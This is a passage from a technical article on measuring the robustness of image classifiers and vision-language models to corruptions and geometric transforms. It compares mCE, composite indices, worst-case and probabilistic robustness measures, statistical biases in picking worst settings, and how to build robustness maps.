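| Contrast | 85.3 | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6 | 97 | 90 | 7 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 102 | 80 | 22 |
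| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 94 | 85 | 9 |
| **mCE** | | **88.9** | **84.7** | **4.2** |

ResNet-18 has the better overall score, but VGG-19 makes fewer errors in fog and under changed brightness. The differences add up to 66 points, and pixelation accounts for 22 of them. (Dividing 66 by 15 gives 4.4 instead of 4.2 because the columns are rounded.) VGG-19 gets about 73% of pixelated images wrong, and ResNet-18 about 57%. Pixelation comes from enlarging a low-resolution image, which may never happen when a camera sends its images directly to a model.

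Imagine a harbour camera that meets fog and changing daylight often, snow and frost now and then, and none of the rest. If fog and brightness each get 40% of the weight, and snow and frost 10% each, VGG-19 scores 74.7 and ResNet-18 scores 75.8. The ranking has reversed. (Where such weights should come from is a question about the exposure distribution.)

The weights have to change a lot before VGG-19 pulls ahead, though. If the evaluator keeps all 15 types and weights the other 13 equally, fog and brightness together need about 73% of the total weight. The published ranking is therefore fairly stable as long as the evaluator cares a little about every type, but it becomes unreliable if they can rule out most of them.

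Subtracting the clean error makes the comparison harder to interpret. VGG-19 gets fewer images wrong than ResNet-18 under changed brightness, about 38.4% against 39.0%. But its clean error is also lower, 27.6% against 30.2%, so its error rises more, and its relative error for brightness is higher, 82 against 67. The operator of the camera is affected by the total error under changed brightness, which is lower for VGG-19.

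The same pattern appears in much newer models. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) lists results at severity 3 for TTT-MAE, which keeps training at test time, and OpenCLIP, which was trained on captioned images from the web. TTT-MAE has the higher reported average accuracy, 64.4% against 62.5%, but OpenCLIP is ahead by 5.0 points in fog and 5.5 in snow. Readers can check the averages only because the paper also prints the 15 individual columns, which average 63.5% for TTT-MAE and 62.7% for OpenCLIP, a lead of 0.8 points instead of 1.9.

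### The case for a single score

A single score is still useful. A team choosing among fifty models under 75 conditions has 3,750 error rates to look at, and people tend to notice the results they were hoping for. A formula fixed in advance keeps them from choosing which results to count, and Hendrycks and Dietterich gave "result cherry picking" as one of the problems they wanted to prevent. Averaging over many conditions also smooths out chance errors. The score lets everyone compare new models with old ones on the same scale, and it gives developers a target to train towards and managers a number to put in a release rule.

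A broad average can also show when a method loses more on some corruptions than it gains on others. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried applying a denoising filter to images before giving them to ResNet-50. The mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the filter removed fine detail from images that had no noise in them. A developer who had tested only on noisy images might well have adopted the filter.

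A single robustness score can also change which model looks best. ResNet-50 has a lower error rate than DenseNet-121 on clean images (23.9% against 25.6%), but DenseNet-121 has a better mCE (73.4 against 76.7).

### Common ground and favourable picks

The claim about common ground has held up well. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, call ImageNet-C the long-standing standard for testing on unfamiliar images, even though they want to replace it. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced a large vision model from Meta, reports ImageNet-C results in a single column, where lower is better. Two rival models, PEcore and SigLIP 2, have nearly the same clean accuracy (89.3% and 89.1%) but score 22.7 and 30.0 on ImageNet-C. DINOv3 scores 19.6. That column is very useful for a first sorting of candidates.

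Papers use the benchmark's data more consistently than they use the name "mCE". *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) uses "mCE" for plain error rates on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of the benchmark. Its figure of 0.459 for Gaussian noise means that the model got 45.9% of the images wrong. Under the original definition, it would mean that the model made 45.9% as many errors as AlexNet. If an evaluator ranks models using both kinds of figure, the ranking will partly reflect which definition each model's developers used.

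A fixed formula limits selective reporting, provided that people report all of it. One figure in the same work compares the new method with its rivals on only five of the 15 corruptions. The figure openly labels them as a subset, and the accompanying text makes no single global claim about robustness, but detailed curves clearly allow a kind of selection that a full average does not. Even with a full average, people can still choose the formula that favours them. A developer promoting ResNet-50 over ResNet-18 would quote mCE, and a competitor could quote relative mCE. Naming the formula before running the tests would prevent this.

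### How much noise the average removes

With $n$ images per test point and accuracy $p$, the standard error at one point is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Averaging over $N$ points would divide this by $\sqrt{N}$ if the points used separate images. On ImageNet-C they use the same ones, and an image that is hard under one corruption tends to be hard under others. If $\gamma$ is the typical correlation between errors at two points, and accuracy is similar everywhere, then

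$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\;\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\gamma}{N}}$$

With 1,000 images and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error at a single point is 1.6 percentage points. Averaging over 75 points would reduce it to 0.18 if each point used an independent set of images. If the same images are used throughout and the results at different points have a correlation of 0.3, it falls only to 0.88, about half the error at a single point. Adding more corruptions barely lowers it any further, so the evaluator needs more images.

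Scores also vary between networks trained in the same way from different random starting points. In one set of experiments with five training runs per method, the spread in average ImageNet-C error ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 points, depending on the method. This variation matters when comparing training methods, but much less when certifying one finished model, because its weights will not change.

### Training towards the score

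Those experiments come from *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, a 2021 study by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie of what happens when developers try to raise their models' ImageNet-C scores. Most developers do this through data augmentation, altering training images at random so that the model learns from more varied pictures. By convention, they leave the 15 test corruptions out of these alterations. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie asked whether leaving them out was enough.

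In a small experiment, researchers trained models on CIFAR-10 with one kind of alteration each and tested them on motion blur, which none of the models had seen. Models trained on shifted, sheared or rotated pictures did much better than a model trained on clean pictures, while colour changes gave no benefit. The training method overlays several altered copies of a picture, and overlaid copies of a shifted picture look a lot like motion blur.

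To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun and colleagues pass images through a trained network before and after an alteration and record the average change in the network's last hidden layer. Call that average change $\phi(t)$ for an alteration $t$. The distance between a training scheme and a test corruption is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|\,\phi(a)-\mathbb{E}[\phi(c)]\,\big\|$$

where $A$ is a large random sample of the scheme's alterations and the expectation averages over samples of the corruption. They take the closest alteration instead of the average one because a few similar examples are enough. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

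They then trained models with 512 schemes, one for every subset of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, though not for brightness, a model's error tended to rise with the distance between its training alterations and the test corruption (rank correlation above 0.6).

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like ImageNet-C, including plasma noise and sparkles. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would have about the same error rate on the new set as on the old one. The errors below are plain averages, not divided by AlexNet's errors.

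| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C (%) | Error, new set (%) | Gain over ordinary training, ImageNet-C | Gain, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

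Patch Gaussian and AugMix have tied averages on ImageNet-C, so no reader could have predicted from those averages how differently they would perform on the new set. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, keeps only an eighth of its advantage there, while AugMix, which mixes many kinds of alteration, keeps more than half.

The new average also depends on which corruptions it includes. Without blue noise and a checkerboard pattern, two of the ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, practically the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. Five models whose robustness came mainly from something other than augmentation did not consistently do worse on the new set than on the old one, so the new set is unlikely to be simply harder.

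Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back some corruptions for the final test, as researchers already do with images. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for developers to tune on, but these are too similar to the main 15 to serve as a separate check. An evaluator could keep a few private corruptions that are unlike the public ones.

Now that models are trained on web images, it is harder to tell which corruptions are new to them. Li and colleagues easily found blurred, noisy and foggy pictures in LAION, a huge web image collection used for training. They argue that a good ImageNet-C score no longer proves that a model can handle something new. Their replacement benchmark uses six artificial distortions, including mosaics and stickers. When they tested 58 models on versions of both benchmarks with 16 broad classes, scores levelled off on ImageNet-C but still varied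 widely on the new benchmark.

This criticism has limited relevance for a safety evaluator. A model that learned to handle fog from many foggy training images can still handle fog, and a road vehicle will probably never encounter a mosaic. Familiarity becomes a problem when someone uses the score to predict performance under conditions that nobody tested. The full benchmark also still separates models, as the gap between DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 shows.

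### A threshold for release

A single score works well for detecting when a model has gotten worse. If a new version scores worse than the old one on a fixed set of tests, something has gone wrong, and the team can hold the release while it investigates. A better score is much weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong, because gains under one corruption can offset losses under another.

Good results on other corruptions can hide complete failure on one. If ResNet-18 got every foggy image wrong, its corruption error for fog would rise from 78 to 122, but its mCE would rise only from 84.7 to about 87.6. That is still better than VGG-19's 88.9, and a rule that accepts any model with an mCE below 88 would accept this one. The rule needs a separate limit for each condition that matters, or a measure of the worst results.

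The units of mCE make it hard to set a threshold. A safety case might require a detector to miss no more than one pedestrian in a thousand under stated conditions. No mCE value translates into such a requirement, because mCE is an average of error rates, each expressed as a multiple of a 2012 network's error rate.

### Properties that a score should have

Another way to judge a formula is to decide beforehand how it should behave. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, did this for models that turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use for classification or estimating depth. They scale each embedding to length one, so it is a point on the surface of a sphere. Robustness then means that perturbing the image does not move the point, and measuring it requires no labels.

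They want a score to have five properties:

- It lies between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning less robust.
- Widening the range of perturbation settings never makes a model look more robust.
- It equals 0 if the embedding never moves.
- It equals 1 if the embeddings for some set of settings are spread so evenly that they add up to zero.
- Rotating the whole space of embeddings makes no difference.

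They compare three formulas. The first is $(1-\cos\alpha)/2$, where $\alpha$ is the largest angle between the embeddings of any two perturbed versions of an image. The second is half the largest straight-line distance between two embeddings. It equals the square root of the first, so both always rank results in the same order. The third, which they call DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings.

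The three formulas give different scores for three embeddings spaced equally around a circle. The embeddings add up to zero, so the score should be 1. The largest angle between them is 120 degrees, which gives 0.75 by the angle formula and 0.87 by the distance formula. DivergenceRadius, the radius of the smallest ball around the three points, is exactly 1. It is the only one of the three formulas that has all five properties.

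The list is useful for testing older scores. SqueezeNet has an mCE of 104.4, so mCE can exceed 100, the value for AlexNet. A plain mean fails the rule about widening the range, since adding mild settings improves the mean. Liu and colleagues satisfy that rule by using extremes instead of averages, but this makes their score sensitive to single settings, as all minimum and maximum measures are.

Because of their third property, a broken model that produces the same embedding for every image would get a perfect score of 0. The formula measures only stability, so an evaluator has to measure correctness separately. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as DivergenceRadius rises, but the relationship is loose. For OpenAI's CLIP model, the embeddings spread out most under defocus blur, but accuracy on ImageNet dropped most under glass blur (by 9.4 points, against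 8.3 for defocus).

The five properties also do not determine how to combine different perturbations. DINO v2, the predecessor of DINOv3, was more stable than a CLIP model of the same size under JPEG compression (a DivergenceRadius of 0.038 against 0.084) but less stable under defocus blur (0.146 against 0.108). Choosing a single winner therefore still requires deciding how much weight to give each perturbation.

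### Adding unlike quantities

Some recent scores go further and combine different kinds of measurement. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, tested seven vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, on multiple-choice problems in chemistry and mathematics. They blurred, cropped and rotated the pictures and lowered their contrast, at four strengths each. Their Robustness Corruption Index (RCI) is a weighted sum in which lower is better:

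$$\mathrm{RCI}=\lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{acc}}+\lambda_2 D_{\mathrm{cal}}+\lambda_3 D_{\mathrm{ent}}+\lambda_4 D_{\mathrm{fail}}$$

$D_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is the share of clean accuracy the model loses. $D_{\mathrm{cal}}$ is the change in calibration error, the typical gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. $D_{\mathrm{ent}}$ is the loss of variety in the answers, which would be large if a model began answering "B" to everything. $D_{\mathrm{fail}}$ covers questions the model got right on the clean picture and wrong on the perturbed one, weighted by how serious each type of failure is. The four terms have equal weight. If a model does not provide confidence values, the index leaves out $D_{\mathrm{cal}}$ and averages the other three.

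The additional terms measure important properties. For example, two models can lose the same amount of accuracy while only one model's confidence drops. A system that hands over to a person at low confidence is safer with that model.

However, adding the terms together makes the result hard to interpret. On the mathematics questions, LLaVA-NeXT's average accuracy was 32.41% with and without perturbation, yet its RCI was 0.203. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 60.19% to 58.16%, but its RCI was better, at 0.149. Perhaps LLaVA-NeXT's answers became less varied or its errors moved to different questions, but the reader would need the four separate terms to find out which.

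On the chemistry questions from MMJEE, a set of Indian entrance examination problems, Claude Opus 4.7 got none of the clean questions right and had an RCI of 0.298. GPT-4.1 got 21.74% right and had an RCI of 0.312, so it was less robust by this index. As with relative mCE, a model with no accuracy to lose looks robust. The accuracy term for Claude Opus 4.7 is undefined, because it divides by a clean accuracy of zero.

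Rehman and Shafique report that the zero recurred in repeated runs with the same prompts and answer parser, but they do not identify its cause. The repetition makes chance an unlikely explanation, but any fault in the parser would also have recurred. All the clean accuracies on this set are multiples of 1/46, which suggests that it has only 46 questions and that GPT-4.1's accuracy has a standard error of about six percentage points. A difference of 0.014 in the index is therefore not worth interpreting.

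Rehman and Shafique chose equal weights because they knew of no theoretical reason to prefer others. When they tried alternative weightings, the scores correlated at about 0.95 to 0.99 with the originals. This suggests that the broad pattern holds under different weights, but models as close as these two could still swap ranks. Equal weights also do not guarantee equal influence. If one term varies between models by 0.5 and another by 0.02, the first almost entirely determines the ranking.

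A score like this is best published alongside its components and clean accuracy. Rehman and Shafique report clean and perturbed accuracy next to the index, which lets readers see the oddities described above.

### What happens inside the network

All these scores measure only a model's outputs. *The Shape of Noise*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, criticises mCE for obscuring how a network amplifies or suppresses a perturbation from layer to layer. It proposes measuring the network's response to a corrupted image at each layer, and finds that the resulting profiles differ recognisably between architectures. Its experiments include injecting perturbations directly into intermediate layers and using the profiles to decide where to stabilise a network.

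The proposal is meant to complement aggregate scores and is mainly useful to people who want to repair a model. Two networks with the same errors in fog might need different repairs, one in its early layers and the other near the output. A robustness map would not distinguish them either, since $r(\theta)$ depends only on final answers.

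## Reporting the worst case and the tail

A model can get every foggy image wrong and still meet a requirement on its average score. An evaluator can catch such failures by reporting the worst results directly.

### Four measures

Worst-cell accuracy, as before, is $\min_i r(\theta_i)$. Worst-case accuracy, the share of images that the model gets right at every test point, is

$$A_{\text{wc}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\;\min_{i}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(T_{\theta_i}(x_j))=y_j\big]$$

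Here is an invented classifier tested on four photographs at three angles.

| Photograph | −15° | 0° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | wrong | right | right |
| Dog | right | wrong | right |
| Cup | right | right | wrong |
| Tree | right | right | right |
| **Accuracy** | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Worst-cell accuracy is 75%, but only the tree is right at all three angles, so worst-case accuracy is 25%. If the bus had failed at every angle and the other photographs at none, both would be 75%. In general,

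$$1-\sum_i\big(1-r(\theta_i)\big)\;\le\;A_{\text{wc}}\;\le\;\min_i r(\theta_i)$$

Worst-cell accuracy is suitable when the camera stays at one setting, such as when it is mounted at a tilt. Worst-case accuracy is suitable when an attacker can pick the angle for each image, or when an object turns through all the angles in front of the camera and a single mistake does harm.

The severe-failure rate is the share of test points at which the model loses more than a stated amount. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, set the limit at a tenth of clean accuracy:

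$$F=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\big\{i:\; r_{\text{clean}}-r(\theta_i)>0.1\,r_{\text{clean}}\big\}$$

A model with a clean accuracy of 90% therefore fails severely wherever its accuracy is below 81%.

The critical threshold is the mildest parameter value at which performance falls below a requirement. *Predicting the Reliability of an Image Classifier under Image Distortion* (2024) uses the same kind of requirement, calling a classifier reliable at a distortion level if its accuracy there is at least $h$. With a requirement of 0.80, models C and D from the blur example both have a threshold between 3 and 4 pixels, although model D has the higher mean over all nine widths.

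A threshold is most useful in units that matter to the operator. For a car approaching a stop sign, low detector confidence matters much more at the stopping distance than at 200 metres. In a simulated drive in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), with extreme weather and a tree partly covering the sign, the detector's mean confidence was about 0.70 at the stopping distance of 25.55 metres, below the required 0.75.

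### Rotated and shifted images

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017; conference version 2019), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues found a large gap between average and worst-case accuracy under ordinary rotations (up to 30 degrees) and shifts (up to about a tenth of the image size). They tried 775 combinations on each image, from 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, and looked for any that produced a wrong answer. They also measured accuracy at randomly chosen settings.

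| Dataset and training | Clean (%) | Random setting (%) | Worst of 775 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, augmented | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

The standard CIFAR-10 model misclassified an image at about 39% of settings on average, but 97% of the images failed at one or more settings. The model's accuracy at the single worst setting cannot be determined from the table and could be anywhere from 2.8% to roughly 61%.

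Augmentation here means training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy at random settings by 5.2 percentage points but worst-case accuracy by only 1.5, and it lowered clean accuracy by 10 points. A developer who tested only random settings would have thought the problem partly solved. Worst-of-10 training did much better. It tries ten random settings for each training picture and trains on the one with the highest loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is.

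The standard models failed even when rotation did not cut off the corners of the pictures. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the tests with each picture on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost, and worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Training against adversarial changes to individual pixels did little to protect models against rotation and shifting. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it even lowered worst-case accuracy under those transformations from 26.0% to 1.2%. A worst-case result therefore applies only to the perturbations that the evaluator searched.

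### Why gradient search failed

Trying 775 settings for every image is slow. Attacks on individual pixels usually follow the gradient instead, repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Engstrom and colleagues applied this method to the angle and the two shifts, with 200 steps per image.

The standard CIFAR-10 model classified 62.7% of the images correctly under the gradient search and 2.8% under the full grid. A single random setting lowered accuracy slightly more than the gradient search did, and the worst of ten random settings lowered it to 20.1%.

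Plots of the loss against angle and shift explain the result. They have many separate peaks, most of them low, and a gradient search climbs whichever peak is nearest. Earlier work on pixel changes had found that the peaks tend to be about equally high, so any of them would do. On MNIST there were fewer peaks, but large flat areas gave the search no direction to follow. An evaluator who reports worst-case accuracy should therefore say how they searched, because a weak search makes a model look robust. (Larger spaces need global search methods.)

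For 50 ImageNet pictures, Engstrom and colleagues plotted every rotation angle that led to a wrong answer, and found these angles scattered in separate patches. A picture might be classified correctly at 10 and 14 degrees but wrongly at 12, so correct answers at both ends of a range do not guarantee correct answers in between.

*Manitest* (2015) measures the smallest geometric transformation that changes a classifier's decision on an image, then averages over images. This is a reasonable measure of how soon failures begin, but it misses what happens past each image's threshold, where the model may soon recover and then fail again under larger transformations. A map of $r(\theta)$ can look smooth even when single images behave this way, because it averages over many images that fail at different values of $\theta$.

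Most images failed at only a few settings, but a significant fraction failed at 20% or more. If an image fails at a share $q$ of the settings, the probability that $k$ random draws include a failure is $1-(1-q)^k$. With ten draws, this probability is 89% for an image that fails at 20% of the settings, but 1.3% for one that fails at a single setting out of 775. Random testing is therefore good at finding images with many failures but poor at finding isolated failures.

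Worst-case accuracy on a grid is an upper limit on the true value, because even 775 settings can miss failures. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, tested this with a finer grid of 7,500 settings, made up of 10 shifts in each direction and 75 angles. For three CIFAR-10 models, worst-case accuracy fell from 68.1% to 65.7%, from 70.4% to 68.3% and from 75.9% to 74.6%. The finer grid took nearly ten times the computation and lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points, so the coarser grid was good enough for most comparisons. However, all three models had been trained for robustness, and the result may not carry over to other models or to perturbations with narrower failure regions.

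### VLM-RobustBench

Worst-case measures are now also used for vision-language models. Saxena and colleagues applied 49 kinds of change to the pictures in two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMBench, which depends heavily on the pictures, and MMMU-Pro, which depends more on reasoning. They applied 42 of the changes at low, middle and high severity and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, at a single setting, for a total of 133 settings. They tested 11 open-weight models, nine in the main comparison and two "thinking" versions separately.

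The mean relative corruption error accounts for how much a model needs the picture. It is the drop in accuracy at each setting, divided by the accuracy the model would lose with no picture at all, averaged over the 133 settings. Unlike mCE, it doesn't use a baseline model.

| Model, on MMBench | Mean relative corruption error (%) | Worst drop (points) | Severe-failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
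| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.5 | 29.4 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.9 | 26.3 | 3.8 |
| Molmo2-8B | 4.4 | 33.9 | 4.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 7.7 | 30.5 | 9.8 |

Molmo2-8B has the third-best average of the nine models but the largest worst drop. It loses 48.4 points without a picture, but its average drop is only about 2.1 points. InternVL3.5-4B has a smaller worst drop but more than twice as many severe failures, in 13 settings against 6. Which of the two is safer depends on which settings cause the severe failures and how often those settings occur, and these columns don't include that information.

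For every model, the worst setting on MMBench was the strongest upsampling, which enlarges the picture by interpolation. A team whose software never enlarges pictures could leave this setting out. Molmo2-8B's worst drop would then shrink from 33.9 to 25.6 points, the fourth largest, and InternVL3.5-8B would have the largest, at 28.8. Readers who saw only the 33.9 could not tell that leaving out upsampling would change the ranking.

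The severe-failure rate has a similar weakness. Both Molmo2 models fail severely at six settings, but the rate does not show whether these are neighbouring or isolated. Like a mean, it also depends on which settings the evaluation includes.

Neither measure accounts for how often a model will encounter each perturbation in use. Turning pictures upside down lowered MMBench scores by an average of 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 high-severity corruptions caused. That drop matters for a drone that can roll over but hardly matters for a camera fixed to a wall.

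### Severity and difficulty

It is tempting to save time by testing only the highest severity, on the assumption that a model which copes with that will cope with anything milder. The benchmark gives good reasons not to. Averaged over nine models on MMBench, low-severity glass blur, which scrambles pixels locally, cost 8.1 points, while high-severity darkening cost 1.6. (A separate table gives the Qwen models a drop of 4.0 points for severe darkening, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.6, but even that is well below their 7.0 for mild glass blur.)

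The labels "low" and "high" are assigned separately within each type of perturbation, which makes the comparison between glass blur and darkening less surprising. A stronger sign that the labels don't match the harm is that glass blur does less damage as its severity rises. The average drop for the InternVL3.5 models was 9.8 points at low severity, 8.3 at middle and 7.1 at high. If the requirement allowed a drop of 8 points, these models would fail at low and middle severity but pass at high. The damage may fall because only the smoothing increases with severity, and heavier smoothing hides some of the scrambling.

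Saxena and colleagues counted how often a drop shrank between one severity and the next. This happened in 30.2% of the sequences on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that these cases reflect true model behaviour because they fixed the random seeds. But fixed seeds only make the results repeatable on the same questions, and a different sample of questions could produce a different order. If a corruption had no effect and the chance errors at the three severities were independent, the drops would be out of order five times in six. Many of the drops on MMMU-Pro are close to zero, so chance probably accounts for a good part of the 56.1%. Chance is a much less likely explanation for glass blur, where the pattern recurs across most of the models.

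The setting that degrades a model most may also differ from the one that degrades the whole system most. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), one camera perturbation had its strongest effect on the model at intensity 4, but the drive failed only at intensity 5. The vehicle still completed its run under several other perturbations that had large effects on the model.

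### Why the largest measured drop is too large

Every measured drop is the true drop plus a chance error. Picking the largest measured drop favours settings where the error happened to be unfavourable, so on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat{\Delta}_i\big]\;\ge\;\max_i \Delta_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the true drop at setting $i$ and $\hat{\Delta}_i$ is the measured one. Worst-cell accuracy is too low for the same reason.

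The size of the bias depends on the number of images. Saxena and colleagues used 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. At an accuracy of 88%, 869 questions give a standard error of 1.1 points, and at 35%, 532 questions give 2.1 points. Drops are more precise than this, because the same questions appear with clean and altered pictures and most answers stay the same. If a share $a$ of the answers goes from right to wrong and a share $b$ from wrong to right, the standard error of the drop is

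$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat{\Delta})=\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

At low severity, the average shares were 1.79% and 1.05% on MMBench, and 2.16% and 1.74% on MMMU-Pro. The standard errors are therefore about 0.57 and 0.86 points.

If none of the 42 low-severity corruptions had any effect, the evaluator would still report a worst drop of about 1.2 points on MMBench and 1.9 on MMMU-Pro, because the largest of 42 independent chance errors is on average about 2.2 standard errors. The true figures are somewhat smaller, since errors on the same questions tend to be correlated. The 8.1-point drop for glass blur is far above these figures, but Qwen3-VL-4B's worst low-severity drop on MMMU-Pro, 2.8 points, is not far above the 1.9 expected by chance.

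The MMMU-Pro sample may also have been smaller than the stated 532 questions. Qwen3-VL-4B's clean accuracy of 31.5% is impossible with 532 questions, since 167 correct answers would give 31.4% and 168 would give 31.6%. All nine published clean accuracies fit a sample of 324. At that size, the worst drop expected from chance alone would be about 2.4 points.

Every drop is measured from the same clean result, so any chance error in that result affects them all. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B scored above its clean accuracy at 74.4% of the settings, which Saxena and colleagues attribute to how little the model relies on the pictures. But the average gain was only about half a point, so a clean score that was low by chance could explain it.

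*Valuing Winners* (2026) examines the same bias in randomised experiments and reports that it is largest with small samples and near-ties, and shrinks when one option clearly stands out. Molmo2-8B's drop under strong upsampling clearly stands out, at 33.9 points against 25.6 for its next-worst corruption, with a standard error of about 1.7. Molmo2-4B's worst drop is 33.1 points, and the 0.8-point difference between the two models is much too small to interpret.

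A simple remedy is to use half of the images to find the worst setting and the other half to measure the model's performance there. The second measurement is an unbiased estimate for that setting, although another setting may be slightly worse. Each half gives noisier estimates than the full set, so the remedy makes most sense when several settings are nearly tied.

Worst-case accuracy does not have this bias when the perturbations are deterministic, like rotations. The evaluator observes whether each image fails somewhere on the grid, so the result is an ordinary average over images. Its error is in the opposite direction, because images that fail only between grid points are counted as correct, which makes the reported accuracy too high.

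### Between the mean and the worst case

Worst-case accuracy treats an image that fails at one setting in a thousand like an image that fails at half of them. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) objects that a classifier can be perfect by this standard only if it withstands every possible perturbation of every input, which will very rarely happen. Probabilistic robustness is a less strict alternative. For one image, it is the probability that the model is right when the setting $\theta$ comes from a stated distribution $D$:

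$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=P_{\theta\sim D}\big[f(T_\theta(x))=y\big]$$

Averaging this over images gives a mean score. Robey and colleagues instead count the images that fail at no more than a share $\rho$ of the settings:

$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{j:\ \mathrm{PR}(x_j)\ge 1-\rho\}$$

This measure equals worst-case accuracy when $\rho=0$ and the grid is finite. For the four photographs above, the measure is 25% at a tolerance of 0.10 but 100% at 0.34, because each failing photograph fails at exactly one angle in three.

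The choice of tolerance can determine which model looks better. Robey and colleagues added small random changes to the pixels of CIFAR-10 images and attacked the models with a gradient search, which works well for pixels.

| Training | Mean, random changes (%) | $\rho=0.10$ | $\rho=0.05$ | $\rho=0.01$ | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.3 | 86.4 | 84.2 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.2 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
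| Probabilistically robust | 93.8 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

Standard training beats adversarial training at a tolerance of 5% but loses to it at 1%. The method that Robey and colleagues propose performs best at all three tolerances but worst under attack. It would therefore suit a camera exposed only to random noise, but would be a very poor choice for a system that somebody wants to fool.

A small tolerance requires many random draws. With 100 draws per image, an image with a true failure rate of 2% has about a 40% chance of passing a 1% limit. To show with 95% confidence that an image fails less than 1% of the time, the evaluator needs about 300 draws without a failure.

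Published figures also differ in which images they count. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 229 models, counts only images that the model classifies correctly before any perturbation. Robey and colleagues' code also counts images the model misclassifies, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues consider a potential inconsistency. Under *PRBench*'s definition, a standard CIFAR-10 model has an average probabilistic robustness of 97.64%, higher than its clean accuracy of 94.85%, and a worst-case accuracy of 0.0%.

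Leaving out the images that a model misclassifies before any perturbation can reverse a comparison. At a tolerance of 1%, Zhang and colleagues report 89.8% for the standard model and 98.0% for an adversarially trained one. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all images that are both correct and stable, which is 85.2% for the standard model and 82.2% for the adversarially trained one. An operator who needs correct answers on every image should use the share of all images.

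The quantile over a map's cells also has a tolerance, but it does not depend on how low the excluded cells score. With a tolerance of 20%, model B's quantile is 0.93 whether its dark, blurred cell scores 0.21 or 0.80. An average over the worst cells does include those low scores. For the worst third of model B's cells, the average is 0.69 when the dark, blurred cell scores 0.21 and 0.89 when it scores 0.80. Robey and colleagues use such a tail average, known in finance as conditional value at risk, to train their models.

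These probabilities all depend on the distribution of settings. When Zhang and colleagues increased the size of the random pixel changes from 0.03 to 0.08, the standard model's probabilistic robustness fell from 97.6% to 76.2%. At the same nominal size of 0.08, drawing the changes from a bell curve instead of a uniform distribution lowered it further, to 61.9%.

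## Drawing and reading a robustness map

Worst-cell accuracy and the severe-failure rate measure how bad a model's results get. A robustness map also shows where in the perturbation space the bad results lie. It needs no extra test runs, because the evaluator already has to measure $r(\theta)$ at every test point to compute any of the scores.

### Running the grid

The evaluator works through five steps:

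1. Fix the grid: the parameters, their ranges and the spacing of the test points.
2. Apply every setting to the same images.
3. Record every prediction and its confidence, together with the image, the setting and any random seed.
4. Plot $r(\theta)$ with its uncertainty.
5. Mark the required level, chosen before the tests.

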